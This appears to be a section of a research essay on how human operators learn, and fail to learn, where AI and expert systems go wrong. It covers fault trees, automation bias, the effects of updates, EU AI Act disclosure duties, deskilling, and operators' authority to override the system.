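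The table shows the share of failures that students and professional mechanics assigned to "all other problems", using results from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average.

| Participants | Branches removed | Full diagram | Shorter diagram | Share that would allow for the omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
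| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In his 1987 chapter, Fischhoff wrote that the mechanics judged the shorter diagram almost as complete as the full one, although it lacked about half of the problems. The missing share was 38% according to the earlier figures, which is still large. The mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems, but Fischhoff suggests they had trouble applying this knowledge to the diagram.

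The mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing failures to the last branch, while students who saw the same shorter diagram moved about a sixth. This difference is uncertain because the experiment included only 29 mechanics. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that such diagrams misled people less when they knew more about the subject, though even these people did not adjust fully. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested several explanations and found that the main problem is that people do not recall causes the diagram omits.

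A doctor who reads a program's rules is in much the same position as the mechanics. She can judge the rules that are there, but nothing on the page reminds her of a missing one. Fischhoff thought the mechanics' expertise would have been more useful if someone had asked them to list specific occasions when a car would not start. An interface could similarly ask the doctor which organisms she suspects before it displays the program's list, and then point out any of hers that the program never considered.

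### Finding the limits of the Pilot's Associate

Developers can search for omissions more systematically. *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, Rouse and Hammer's report for NASA, starts with the example of an aircraft whose landing gear does not appear to be locked. The gear may be unlocked, or the indicator light's circuit may have failed. A program that does not represent the circuit will confidently conclude that the gear is unlocked.

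They call this a modelling limit and list ten types. Four concern the model itself, which may be incomplete (as in this example), inaccurate, wrong altogether, or correct but at the wrong level of detail for the task. The other six concern its inputs and outputs. Inputs may take unexpected values, and the model may lack a relevant input or use an irrelevant one. The same three things can go wrong with its outputs.

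Software can check a knowledge base for rules that contradict each other or lead nowhere, but a consistent set of rules can still omit the indicator light. Test flights have a similar weakness. As Rouse and Hammer put it, "it is difficult to know what you do not know," and the people who plan the flights are unlikely to include conditions they have never thought of.

Their method relies on an experienced practitioner to supply the missing knowledge. They tried it on the Pilot's Associate, an experimental program for fighter aircraft. Part of this program inferred a pilot's plans and goals from his actions and chose which information to display. The evaluator asks the pilot, during a simulated mission, whether he agrees with the current display. If he doesn't, the evaluator works backwards:

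1. Find the information requirement that produced the display, such as a need to know the range of an enemy aircraft.
2. Find the plan that created this requirement and ask whether the pilot is really following that plan.
3. If he is, the fault lies in the link between the plan and the information. If he isn't, continue to the actions or goals that led the program to infer the plan.

A pilot's acceptance of a display tells the evaluator little, because the pilot may just not have noticed a problem. Rouse and Hammer therefore suggest also offering displays that are inappropriate according to the program's knowledge base. If the pilot rejects one of these, that supports the knowledge base much more strongly.

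The trial had one participant, a retired US Air Force pilot with 5,000 hours of flying experience, who watched a recorded mission in a simulator. It revealed 22 problems in 37 minutes. The program mostly did what its designers had planned, but many of the problems came from things they had not included in the knowledge base. For example, the knowledge base could not represent the pilot's need to know the positions of cooperating aircraft or the later parts of his route. The trial found only one wrong numerical setting, although the program had more than 500 information requirements with five to ten settings each.

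The evaluators made little use of the backward search because it soon reached a dead end. When the program could not represent what the pilot wanted, there was no faulty link to find.

A test with one pilot and one mission can't show how many limits the method would miss. The pilot also knew the Pilot's Associate very well, and some of his complaints were about displays that a person had selected when making the recording. Rouse and Hammer recommend continuing such tests as long as they reveal new types of problem, which probably means as long as the system is in use. They wanted to repair the faults, but a list of them would also help pilots who had to fly with the program before it was fixed.

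### What people learn from use

If developers cannot find every limit, operators might learn the rest from experience. A study of blood-vessel videos by Inkpen and colleagues is a good test of this, because the AI's errors followed a simple pattern. A simulated assistant advised volunteers playing Stall Catchers, an online game that supports Alzheimer's research, on whether each vessel was flowing or stalled. The assistant was right 75% of the time. One version was right about 95% of the stalled vessels and 55% of the flowing ones. A second reversed these figures, and a third was equally accurate on both.

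The two lopsided versions were therefore nine times as likely to be wrong about one kind of vessel as about the other. Volunteers first used the assistant with feedback after every decision, then without feedback. Afterwards, 72% said they did not know, or were unsure whether they knew, what types of error it made. Most (62%) thought it made equal numbers of errors on both kinds of vessel, whichever version they had used. Of the 33 people who had used a lopsided version and answered this question, only 9 correctly picked the kind of vessel it was wrong about more often.

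The volunteers did somewhat better in practice than these answers suggest. They rejected about 68% of the wrong advice from the version that reported too many stalls, compared with 48% from the version that missed stalls. Most of them were already better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they could often see that a vessel marked as stalled was flowing. A designer who knows which cases operators judge well can tune a system to make its errors on those cases, without operators having to learn anything about the system.

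The volunteers' ratings of the assistant rose from 2.45 to 3.32 out of 5 after the feedback stopped. One likely reason is that they no longer found out about many of its mistakes.

Most operators work without such feedback. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 conversations between people and language models. In 79% of the cases where something went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of these users may have noticed and said nothing, but anyone who did not notice had one more apparent success to base their opinion of the model on.

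### Why rare errors teach little

Even an operator who learns the right answer to every case may see too few errors to find a pattern. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases, independently of one another, the chance that 100 cases contain no error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37.

More than a third of operators would therefore finish their first 100 cases without seeing the system fail. To have a 95% chance of seeing one failure, an operator needs 299 cases. A single failure also does not show what kind of case the system gets wrong. If the system gave bad advice about one elderly patient with kidney disease, the operator cannot tell whether the problem was her age, her kidneys or something else. Seeing ten failures would take 1,000 cases on average.

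Operators also miss some of the errors in the cases they review. If a system errs in 1% of cases and a reviewer recognises only half of those errors, the chance of finding none in 100 cases rises to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%.

This arithmetic applies to a pilot scheme that began in Utah in October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The table shows the chance that the cases contain no error for three hypothetical error rates, assuming one prescription per patient.

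| Error rate | First 100 patients | First 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

The first stage is a reasonable test for a bad system, since one that was wrong 5% of the time would almost certainly make a mistake during it. It is much less useful for learning where a good system fails. At an error rate of 1%, the physician could expect about five errors among 500 patients, and would discover most of them only after the patient had received the prescription. The scheme also limits the possible harm by letting the AI choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

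Fischhoff foresaw this difficulty with systems that "fail so seldom that there is little opportunity to learn". He suggested that it might sometimes be better to automate less, which could cause more errors overall but fewer catastrophic ones. He admitted that this would be hard to prove because catastrophes are rare. He was also thinking of how people gradually lose skill when they seldom have to act. For the narrower problem of learning where a system fails, a developer can collect errors from thousands of cases and show operators a selection.

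Simulators train operators for emergencies, and Fischhoff warned of two drawbacks. Trouble is frequent in a simulator, so people expect it there and may be slower to recognise it at work. Trainers may also share the designers' misconceptions about the system, in which case the exercises will leave out the dangers the designers overlooked.

### Telling people where an AI fails

The most direct approach is to describe the system's weaknesses in words. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this in the experiment on fake hotel reviews and bird photographs that Vaccaro and colleagues used to illustrate their meta-analysis. The experiment's third task was classifying satellite images. The 225 participants worked alone, with an AI's answers, or with the AI's answers and short descriptions of its weaknesses, such as "the model is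 20% accurate for this type of instance".

Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide exactly where it would fail:

| Cases | AI's accuracy | Description shown | Example from the hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | No | Reviews in general |
| 5 | 40% | Yes | Fewer than 50 words |
| 5 | 20% | Yes | More than three exclamation marks |

On the reviews and the birds, people with the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone. On the satellite images, where unaided people were already right about 90% of the time, nothing made a significant difference. But the descriptions did not significantly raise overall accuracy on any task compared with the AI's answers alone. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

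Describing the AI's failures helped most clearly with photographs of two similar woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people who had no AI, because they followed its mistakes. Those who were also warned that the AI confused the two species did no worse than people without the AI, because they could tell the woodpeckers apart once they knew to look for themselves.

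The warnings did not improve accuracy on the hotel reviews they described. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know what to do with them, since people can hardly tell real reviews from fake ones. But participants could have used the warnings without this skill, because there were only two possible answers. If the AI is right 20% of the time on reviews with many exclamation marks, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared, and accepted it otherwise, would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%. The AI alone scored 73%, and participants scored lower. A better warning would add that the opposite answer is usually right for reviews like this one.

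Cabrera and colleagues think people with descriptions also relied more on the AI when no warning appeared. This was sensible in the experiment, where the AI was right in 95% of those cases. It would be dangerous if the developer had missed a weakness, because operators would take the lack of a warning as a sign of safety. A list of known failures is a kind of fault tree, and the mechanics' results suggest that readers will underestimate what it leaves out.

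The descriptions had no significant effect on how much participants trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or whether they wanted to use it again. This experiment gives no evidence that people will abandon a product if they learn its weaknesses, a concern developers may have.

Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be simple, limited to common or serious failures, and clear about what to do. They explain that a developer might describe a failure instead of repairing it because suitable training examples can be expensive or hard to obtain. Developers have also reported that fixing one fault in a learned model may cause others that seem unrelated.

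### Teaching with examples and learned rules

Operators who read a warning may still not recognise the cases it applies to, so other researchers have added practice. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), participants work through nine examples chosen to show when the AI is more reliable than they are and when it isn't. They answer each one or defer to the AI, then see the correct answer and the AI's prediction. They also see two similar examples and write a sentence about what these have in common, which is meant to help them recognise such cases later. Participants have to work out the rule themselves, so they may get it wrong.

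Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, have software write the rules instead. The method has three steps:

1. Place all the cases on a mathematical map on which similar cases lie close together, and search for regions where people rely on the AI too much or too little.
2. Give a language model examples from inside and outside each region, and have it write and refine a description of what sets the region apart.
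3. Teach people these descriptions before they start work.

For example, a region in a set of traffic photographs might contain those taken at night in the rain. The method starts from how people behave, so it does not waste their time on failures they already handle well. Mozannar and colleagues tested it on object detection and question answering, and report that it can make people and AI more accurate together.

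*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) starts from the finding that this kind of teaching has failed to improve people's results with language models. It proposes measuring whether people can predict the model's errors, rather than whether they and the model answer more questions correctly. This is reasonable, because someone who learns that a model is unreliable on tax law may still not know any tax law. By this measure, teaching improved predictions in 10 subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, but worsened them in 4 others. The paper suggests that some descriptions of the model's failures were harder to apply than others. For instance, someone who learns that a model fails on "questions with several steps" has to decide what counts as a step.

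Another way to teach operators about a failure is to change one thing in a case and show whether the output changes. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2021) did this with a program that answers questions about photographs. If someone removes oranges from a picture and the program's count stays the same, the viewer learns that the program counts badly. A random selection of photographs and questions might never reveal this.

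In a study by Alipour and colleagues, participants saw a program's answer to a question about a photograph. Some then saw its answers to the same question for two altered versions, with different objects digitally erased. Others saw real photographs that had a different correct answer. In one test, participants predicted whether erasing another object would change the program's answer. In a second, they predicted whether the program would be right about a new photograph, and only this test measures whether people can anticipate its errors. The researchers report that people who had seen altered versions were better overall at predicting changes, and that real photographs were the most effective examples, though artificial ones could also work well.

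All these methods require someone to have already found a stable pattern of failures. They also cannot replace a confidence figure for each individual case, because the system rarely fails on every case that fits a pattern.

### Language models and human ideas of difficulty

People normally judge whether a colleague can do a task by how difficult it is. They assume that someone who can solve an equation can also add, and that someone who struggles with simple French should not translate a contract. These assumptions save a lot of testing, but they can fail with language models.

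In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan showed people how someone or something had answered one question and asked how this changed their expectations about another. They used about 19,000 of these judgements, across 79 tasks, to work out which questions people would choose to give a model after seeing some of its answers. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models sometimes did worse on the questions people would choose to give them. People see a stronger model's impressive answers and expect it to succeed on other questions that it gets wrong.

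In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues tested several families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models failed more often on questions people find harder, but no level of difficulty was low enough for people to safely stop checking the answers. Newer models also gave more wrong answers where older ones had avoided the question, and people who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones. An operator could therefore use difficulty as a rough guide to the error rate, but not to separate safe questions from unsafe ones.

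Both papers studied models that are now old, and today's models make far fewer mistakes on such tasks. In the best available comparison, which is indirect, Potts and Sudhof replaced the responses in conversations from around 2024 with responses from three present-day models. Failures became much less common, but most were still the kind that users do not visibly react to, and the mix of failure types looked much the same. This suggests that users of newer models still get little help in noticing failures, and with fewer to see, they have less chance of learning any pattern from experience. The comparison does not test whether the remaining failures follow human ideas of difficulty.

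A designer can check directly what people expect of a particular model. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes a way to do this. People first learn about an AI tool from examples of its work, including its errors. They then decide how much they would pay to have it attempt each of several new diagrams, knowing they will receive a reward if it succeeds. If they would pay a lot for help with a kind of task where the tool usually fails, they overestimate it on that task, and that failure should be near the top of the list of warnings.

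### When an update makes old knowledge wrong

What operators learn about a system applies only to the version they learned it from. Bansal and colleagues, in work from 2019 on updates to AI systems, proposed a compatibility score for a new version:

(cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right).

Suppose an update raises a system's accuracy from 80 to 90 cases out of 100 by fixing 15 of the 20 old failures and breaking 5 cases that used to be right. The new version keeps 75 of the 80 old successes, so its score is 94%. Another update might also reach 90 by fixing 10 failures and breaking nothing, for a score of 100%.

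The two updates are equally accurate but can have very different effects. In this example, an operator has learned exactly which 20 cases the old version gets wrong. She handles those herself, with 70% accuracy, and accepts the system's answer on the other 80. The table shows how many cases she and the system together get right before and after she learns where the new version fails.

| Version | System alone | Operator who knows only the old failures | Operator who knows the current failures |
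|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 94 | 94 |
| Update that breaks 5 cases | 90 | 89 | 97 |
| Update that breaks none | 90 | 94 | 97 |

After the first update, the system is 10 points better, but the operator's results are 5 points worse. She accepts the 5 newly wrong answers because the system had always been right on those cases. The 15 newly corrected answers don't help her at first because she still handles those cases herself. Before the update, her results were 14 points better than the system's, but now she would do slightly better by accepting every answer.

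She can eventually get more cases right than before, 97, but only after she discovers the new failures. These make up 5% of her cases, and she has good reason not to check them.

Fischhoff warned that refinements can cause this kind of harm. He concluded that an improvement should be very large to justify upsetting what operators are used to. Many supposedly safe systems, he wrote, work only because the people running them have learned by trial and error to deal with problems that are not supposed to happen. Designers may not know that this knowledge exists, so they can destroy it without noticing.

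The compatibility score lets a developer measure part of this risk before releasing an update, but it counts every broken case equally. Five broken cases scattered at random damage an operator's understanding less than five of the same type that she has learned to accept without looking, though the scattered ones are harder to warn her about. When the broken cases have something in common, the developer can tell operators what it is. Cabrera and colleagues suggest repeating the failure analysis for each new version and giving operators the revised descriptions with it. In the example, a note that correctly identified the 5 new failures and the 15 repairs could take the operator straight to 97.

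Fischhoff reported that telling people about an error in their judgement has little effect unless they also learn how to think differently about specific problems. A note telling operators which cases the system has started to get wrong is therefore probably not enough. An operator who has accepted a certain kind of answer for two years may need to practise on a few of these cases before she stops accepting it.

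### What the European Union will require

The EU's AI Act makes part of this disclosure a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, and the known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also report how well the system performs for the specific groups of people it is meant for. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output.

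An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 13 addresses the organisation that uses the system, and that organisation still has to pass the information on to operators in a form they can use. A hospital could receive a full account of a program's weaknesses and never show it to its doctors. Article 14 comes closer to the operator's needs, but a provider could try to meet it with a page of general warnings. Neither article requires a test of whether operators can recognise cases where the system is likely to fail.

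Providers can also disclose only the limits they know or could foresee. The designers of the Pilot's Associate could not have listed the need for the positions of cooperating aircraft, because they had not thought of it until a pilot complained. For updates, Article 13 requires the instructions to describe changes that the provider planned when the system was first assessed. It does not specifically require providers to say which kinds of case a new version gets wrong that the old one got right, so a provider could accurately report that accuracy had risen from 80% to 90% and leave operators to discover the five newly wrong cases themselves.

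## Deciding to override under working conditions

An operator may know enough to recognise an error and still miss it, as people did with the three-bathroom apartment. Operators at work also have other tasks, limited time, and colleagues who may ask afterwards why they ignored the program.

### From noticing a cue to taking over

The National Academies panel on nuclear safety warned in 1988 that operators may not look at the right data at the right time, even if all of it is legible and within reach. It described mechanical counters that showed the position of a device under automatic control. The counters clicked whenever the device moved, so operators could hear what the controller was doing while they looked at something else. A silent screen could show the position just as accurately, but operators would have to remember to look at it.

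Alarm tiles have a similar advantage. Each tile has a fixed place on the wall, and operators can learn a lot from which ones are lit. When designers replaced the tiles with a computerised chronological list, it showed the same data without the layout, and at least one plant went back to tiles.

Fischhoff wanted to know what happens after a cue makes an operator suspicious. Suppose a program recommends drug doses based on body weight. A patient weighs 154 pounds, or 70 kilograms, but someone has typed 154 into the field for kilograms. The program recommends 2.2 times the correct dose, and the pharmacist notices that it is unusually high.

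To confirm her suspicion, she needs a source that doesn't depend on the patient's record, such as a call to the ward, because repeating the calculation from the record would only reproduce the mistake. If she finds the error, she has to decide how much else to doubt. It might affect only this dose, every dose for this patient, or every patient the same person weighed. She can still trust the program's formula, which worked correctly on a wrong number. Fischhoff called the beliefs that survive such an error the "residual core of solid beliefs about the system".

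He also asked what operators take as a sign that control is restored, and how one override affects their later behaviour. When the pharmacist corrects the weight, the program recommends a normal dose. This is good evidence that the problem is solved for this patient, but no evidence about other patients. She may check every dose for the next week. If her suspicion had been wrong, she might hesitate to call the ward again. Most of the experiments described so far recorded only whether people accepted each answer, so we can learn little from them about these later steps.

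Overriding a program can also leave the operator with a harder problem than judging its advice. The pharmacist can work out a new dose in a minute, but someone who takes over a power plant may face a situation that nobody planned for. Fischhoff suggested two aids for such situations. A simulator would show the consequences of each possible cause or response. Statistics would show how similar systems had behaved, including which actions leave the best chance of recovery if they fail.

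### Responsibility without authority

How much evidence an operator needs before overriding depends partly on the consequences they would face for a mistake. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods asked whether the operator's authority to override an expert system is real. People who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over both the authority to decide and responsibility for the result. An expert system takes over most of the problem-solving, but the operator remains responsible.

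*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes how people judge an operator's decision after something has gone wrong. They will blame an operator for rejecting advice that was right or following advice that was wrong. They may even blame an operator who correctly suspected the advice but then failed to solve the problem alone. Woods feared that operators would respond by no longer judging the advice, and would instead always reject the program's answer or, if the consequences of a mistaken override were too serious, never reject it.

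Fischhoff added that the social stakes rise with the physical ones, because an operator who overrides a system takes responsibility for it and implicitly challenges its designers. He also criticised the instruction to "avoid all errors" because it implies that time and money don't matter. Where they do matter, staff have to weigh them against errors without guidance.

Woods and colleagues recount Larry Hirschhorn's study of a nuclear plant, which shows how people cope with such a bind. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's managers required staff to follow written procedures word for word. But the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and getting permission to change them was slow. Staff could be wrong whether they broke a procedure or followed a bad one. They developed a hidden way of working, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not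 what he said".

That case concerned written instructions rather than a program's advice. Woods and colleagues also acknowledge that research on the subject is limited, though they find its results consistent. The case still suggests that a button marked "reject" doesn't give an operator much authority. If a hospital makes doctors justify rejections in writing but not acceptances, they will probably want stronger evidence before rejecting advice.

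### Technicians and an expert system in charge

*Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) is the best-known early study of people working under a program's direction. The researchers observed technicians of varying experience using an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The program prompted the technician for an observation or a measurement, then chose the next question once the technician had answered, and continued until it reached a diagnosis.

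This works if the program asks the right questions and the technician answers them all correctly. In practice, sessions often did not go as expected. Some faults were beyond what the program could diagnose, and some machines were in an unusual condition. Instructions left out details that the technician had to fill in, and people made mistakes that they had to discover and undo. Suppose a technician puts a probe on the wrong pin and reports zero volts. The program will base its conclusions and further questions on that reading. Unless the technician realises that the questions no longer make sense, he or she may spend an hour investigating a working part.

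Technicians who passively followed the program were more likely to pursue unproductive lines of investigation and reach dead ends than those who took an active part. The active ones used their own knowledge of the equipment to interpret the program's requests and notice when it was going wrong. However, nobody assigned technicians to be active or passive, so those who knew more about the equipment may have been more willing to take an active part, and they would probably have done better anyway.

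Roth and colleagues concluded that designers should let the user manage the problem and treat the program as one resource among several, rather than have the user gather data for the machine. Woods, who took part in the study, had made a similar argument in 1985, when he complained that designers were asking how to use a person to connect the machine to its surroundings instead of how to connect the machine to its user.

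He found an example of this attitude in a proposal to make doctors more willing to accept the program by letting them enter facts they considered important, even if the program would not use them. A doctor who had entered such a fact would assume the program had taken it into account, and would lose one of her best reasons for doubting the answer.

Woods also quotes an account of engineers who design integrated circuits with a program that does the wiring itself. When the program leaves five wires unconnected, the engineer has to connect them without knowing why it put everything else where it did, and so must think through the whole problem from the beginning. The unconnected wires make it obvious that the engineer has to override the program, but the program doesn't help the engineer do it.

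Woods and colleagues report that nuclear operators in real and simulated accidents failed in two ways when instructions didn't fit the situation. They either kept following the instructions when they should have adapted them, or recognised the problem but adapted them badly, for example by missing a side effect. Better error detection would prevent only the first kind of failure. To prevent the second, people need to know what each step is for. Woods and colleagues cite an experiment by Smith and Goodman in which people assembling an electrical circuit made more errors with a bare list of steps than with instructions that also explained the circuit's structure and function.

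*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) reduced these lessons to two properties. Observability means users can see what the system is doing and what it will do next. Directability means they can easily redirect it when they see a need to. The expert system in the 1987 study had little directability. A current language model has more, since a technician can interrupt it and write that the zero reading was a mistake. But a model that tends to agree with its user may also change direction when the correction is wrong.

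### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own checking. It produces errors of commission and errors of omission. For example, a program might warn pharmacists about dangerous drug combinations. A pharmacist who withdraws a safe drug because of a false warning makes an error of commission. One who dispenses a dangerous combination because the program gave no warning makes an error of omission.

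*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in using AI. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. The researchers inserted deliberate errors into the advice for half of the doctors, on three of the six cases. The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

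If the flawed advice affected only the three cases it concerned, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. The comparison group had correct advice on the same cases, so part of the difference is the benefit of that advice, not automation bias. To isolate the harm from the flawed advice, the study would have needed a third group with no AI advice.

Experience seems to give some protection against wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced scored 82% and 45%, so even they were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

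Both experiments studied wrong advice, so they measured errors of commission. Errors of omission may be harder to prevent because there is no answer on the screen to question. As Fischhoff observed, when no alarm goes off, someone still has to judge whether everything is all right. The pharmacist's program gives no warning when it has checked a combination and found it safe, but it may also give none when one of the drugs is missing from its database.

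People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system that is right. Woods describes an analysis he did with Robert Sorkin of an automatic monitor that alerts a person, who then investigates. How well the two perform together depends heavily on how readily the monitor raises an alarm and on the person's workload. To see why, suppose 10 of every 1,000 cases contain a fault.

| Monitor's setting | Faults detected | False alarms | Alarms that are genuine |
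|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9.9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 9% |
| Cautious | 9 of 10 | 9.9 of 990 | 48% |

The sensitive setting catches slightly more faults, but ten out of eleven of its alarms are false, and a busy operator will soon stop investigating them properly. With the cautious setting, the operator finds a fault in nearly half of the investigations, so the monitor and operator together may perform better with it.

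### Deciding before seeing the advice

Making people think first can stop them from adopting an answer too easily. Woods considered it plausible that users would judge a program's solution by working out their own and comparing the two, and the third apartment experiment gave this idea some support.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people online to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrate but keep its taste much the same. In one design, people made a choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. In a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

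These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was greater for people whose questionnaire answers showed that they enjoy effortful thinking, so those who most needed a push to think may have gained the least.

An experiment with professionals found a more serious drawback. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record provisional findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

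The override condition shows when this kind of general reluctance does harm. In the earlier 90/70 example, the operator overrode 60% of the correctable errors and 30% of the good advice, and the pair was right in 86.1% of cases. Suppose that committing to an answer first raises both rates by half, to 90% and 45%. Accuracy is then

90 − 0.45 × 27 + 0.9 × 7 = 84.15%.

The operator now catches nearly every error that he could correct, and over-reliance is much lower, but he and the system together make more mistakes than before. If committing first had raised the first rate to 90% and left the second at 30%, accuracy would have risen to 88.2%. When researchers report only a fall in over-reliance, readers cannot tell whether accuracy rose or fell.

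The other objection is that extra effort is unrealistic under time pressure. A radiologist who reads 80 scans a day would lose 40 minutes to a 30-second delay on each one, and in an emergency even a single 30-second delay may be too long. Working out a full answer before seeing the program's would take even longer and remove most of the time savings that lead many employers to buy such systems. Staff who dislike the delay may also type in an arbitrary answer to get past it.

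The objection is strong against delaying every answer, but weaker if the delay applies only to a few cases where an error is likely or would be serious. If the program delays its answer on only 8 of the 80 scans, the added time falls to 4 minutes. But somebody has to choose those 8 scans well, and the radiologist may take the lack of a delay on the other 72 as a sign that those answers are safe.

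An operator who solves each case independently may also duplicate the program's work without adding much to it. Woods called this arrangement redundant, as opposed to a diverse one, in which the two partners contribute different things. Changing who works first cannot expose an error that both partners have made, as would happen if the pharmacist repeated the dose calculation from the same record.

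### Losing the skill to disagree

People who follow good advice for years may lose the ability to recognise bad advice. Fischhoff feared this would happen with systems that rarely fail, and Woods had the same worry about diagnosis and other mental skills. Woods quoted a warning from the Council for Science and Society that people develop an art or science successfully only if they regularly practise what they know.

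The loss matters most when the operator has to take over. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that something has usually gone wrong with the process by then, so controlling it requires unusual actions, and the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. Someone who has only watched the machine is likely to be less skilled, and correcting for clumsy control adds to the workload. Idaszak and Hulin (1989) likewise linked passive monitoring to operators who cannot switch from routine scanning to finding and fixing a failure. They partly blamed training that teaches fixed responses to fixed signals.

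Some clinical evidence now supports this fear. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced an AI system that points out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study included only examinations that doctors carried out without the AI. In these, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

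A fall of six percentage points is large for doctors who were all experienced. But the study was observational, so differences between the patients, or in how busy the centres were, could explain some of the fall. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or had got used to a screen that directed their attention. Reliance on the screen would be easier to reverse than lost skill, but just as dangerous for a patient when the AI wasn't working.

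Lost skill also makes it harder to override well. If the operator in the 90/70 example declines from 70% accuracy to 60%, the share of cases where only the system is right rises from 27% to 36%, and the share where only he is right falls from 7% to 6%. To match the system alone, he must then override correctable errors at 6 times the rate at which he overrides good advice, up from 3.9 times. His decline strengthens the case for letting the system decide alone, which would give him even less practice.

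The 1988 nuclear panel thought a different division of work might prevent this. It cited early research suggesting that a highly automated plant could still give the operator a continuously active part in controlling it. In a hospital, doctors might work without the AI on some cases. If a doctor is right 90% of the time and the AI 98%, having the doctor handle one case in ten alone means 0.8 fewer correct decisions per hundred cases. The hospital can recover much of that loss by running the AI on those cases afterwards and having someone review the disagreements. The doctor then gets practice and feedback, and the main remaining drawback is the extra time.

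### Testing an interface with practised operators

The nuclear panel also recommended testing new aids in simulator experiments, with operators who had practised with the proposed system for "probably a minimum of 50-100 hours". It said the tests should include faults that were unknown or beyond what the designers had allowed for, and cascading faults, in which many small failures combine and place heavy demands on the operator's thinking.

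Current findings come mostly from operators with much less than 50 hours of experience. A typical study has about 30 cases, which take an hour at two minutes each, whereas 50 hours would cover 1,500. If the system were wrong 1% of the time, an operator would probably see no errors in one hour but about 15 in 50 hours.

Researchers run short experiments with far more system errors than operators see at work. For the doctors in Pakistan who received flawed advice, the advice contained errors in half of their cases. Such frequent errors may make people more suspicious than they would be at work, so real automation bias could be worse than the experiments suggest. But experienced operators also learn a system's quirks, and they have more to lose from a mistake than a volunteer who earns a few dollars. A one-hour study can't show which of these influences is stronger after several months.

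Short studies also tend to present one independent case after another. In a cascading fault, a failed sensor might give the program a wrong temperature. The program then recommends opening a valve, and opening it sets off three alarms elsewhere. The operator has to trace the trouble back to the sensor while the situation changes and the program keeps giving advice based on the wrong temperature. An interface that works well for 30 separate photographs may be useless in such a fault. For computerised emergency procedures, the panel also wanted to see whether a crew could complete them in time, and what would happen with a smaller crew than usual.

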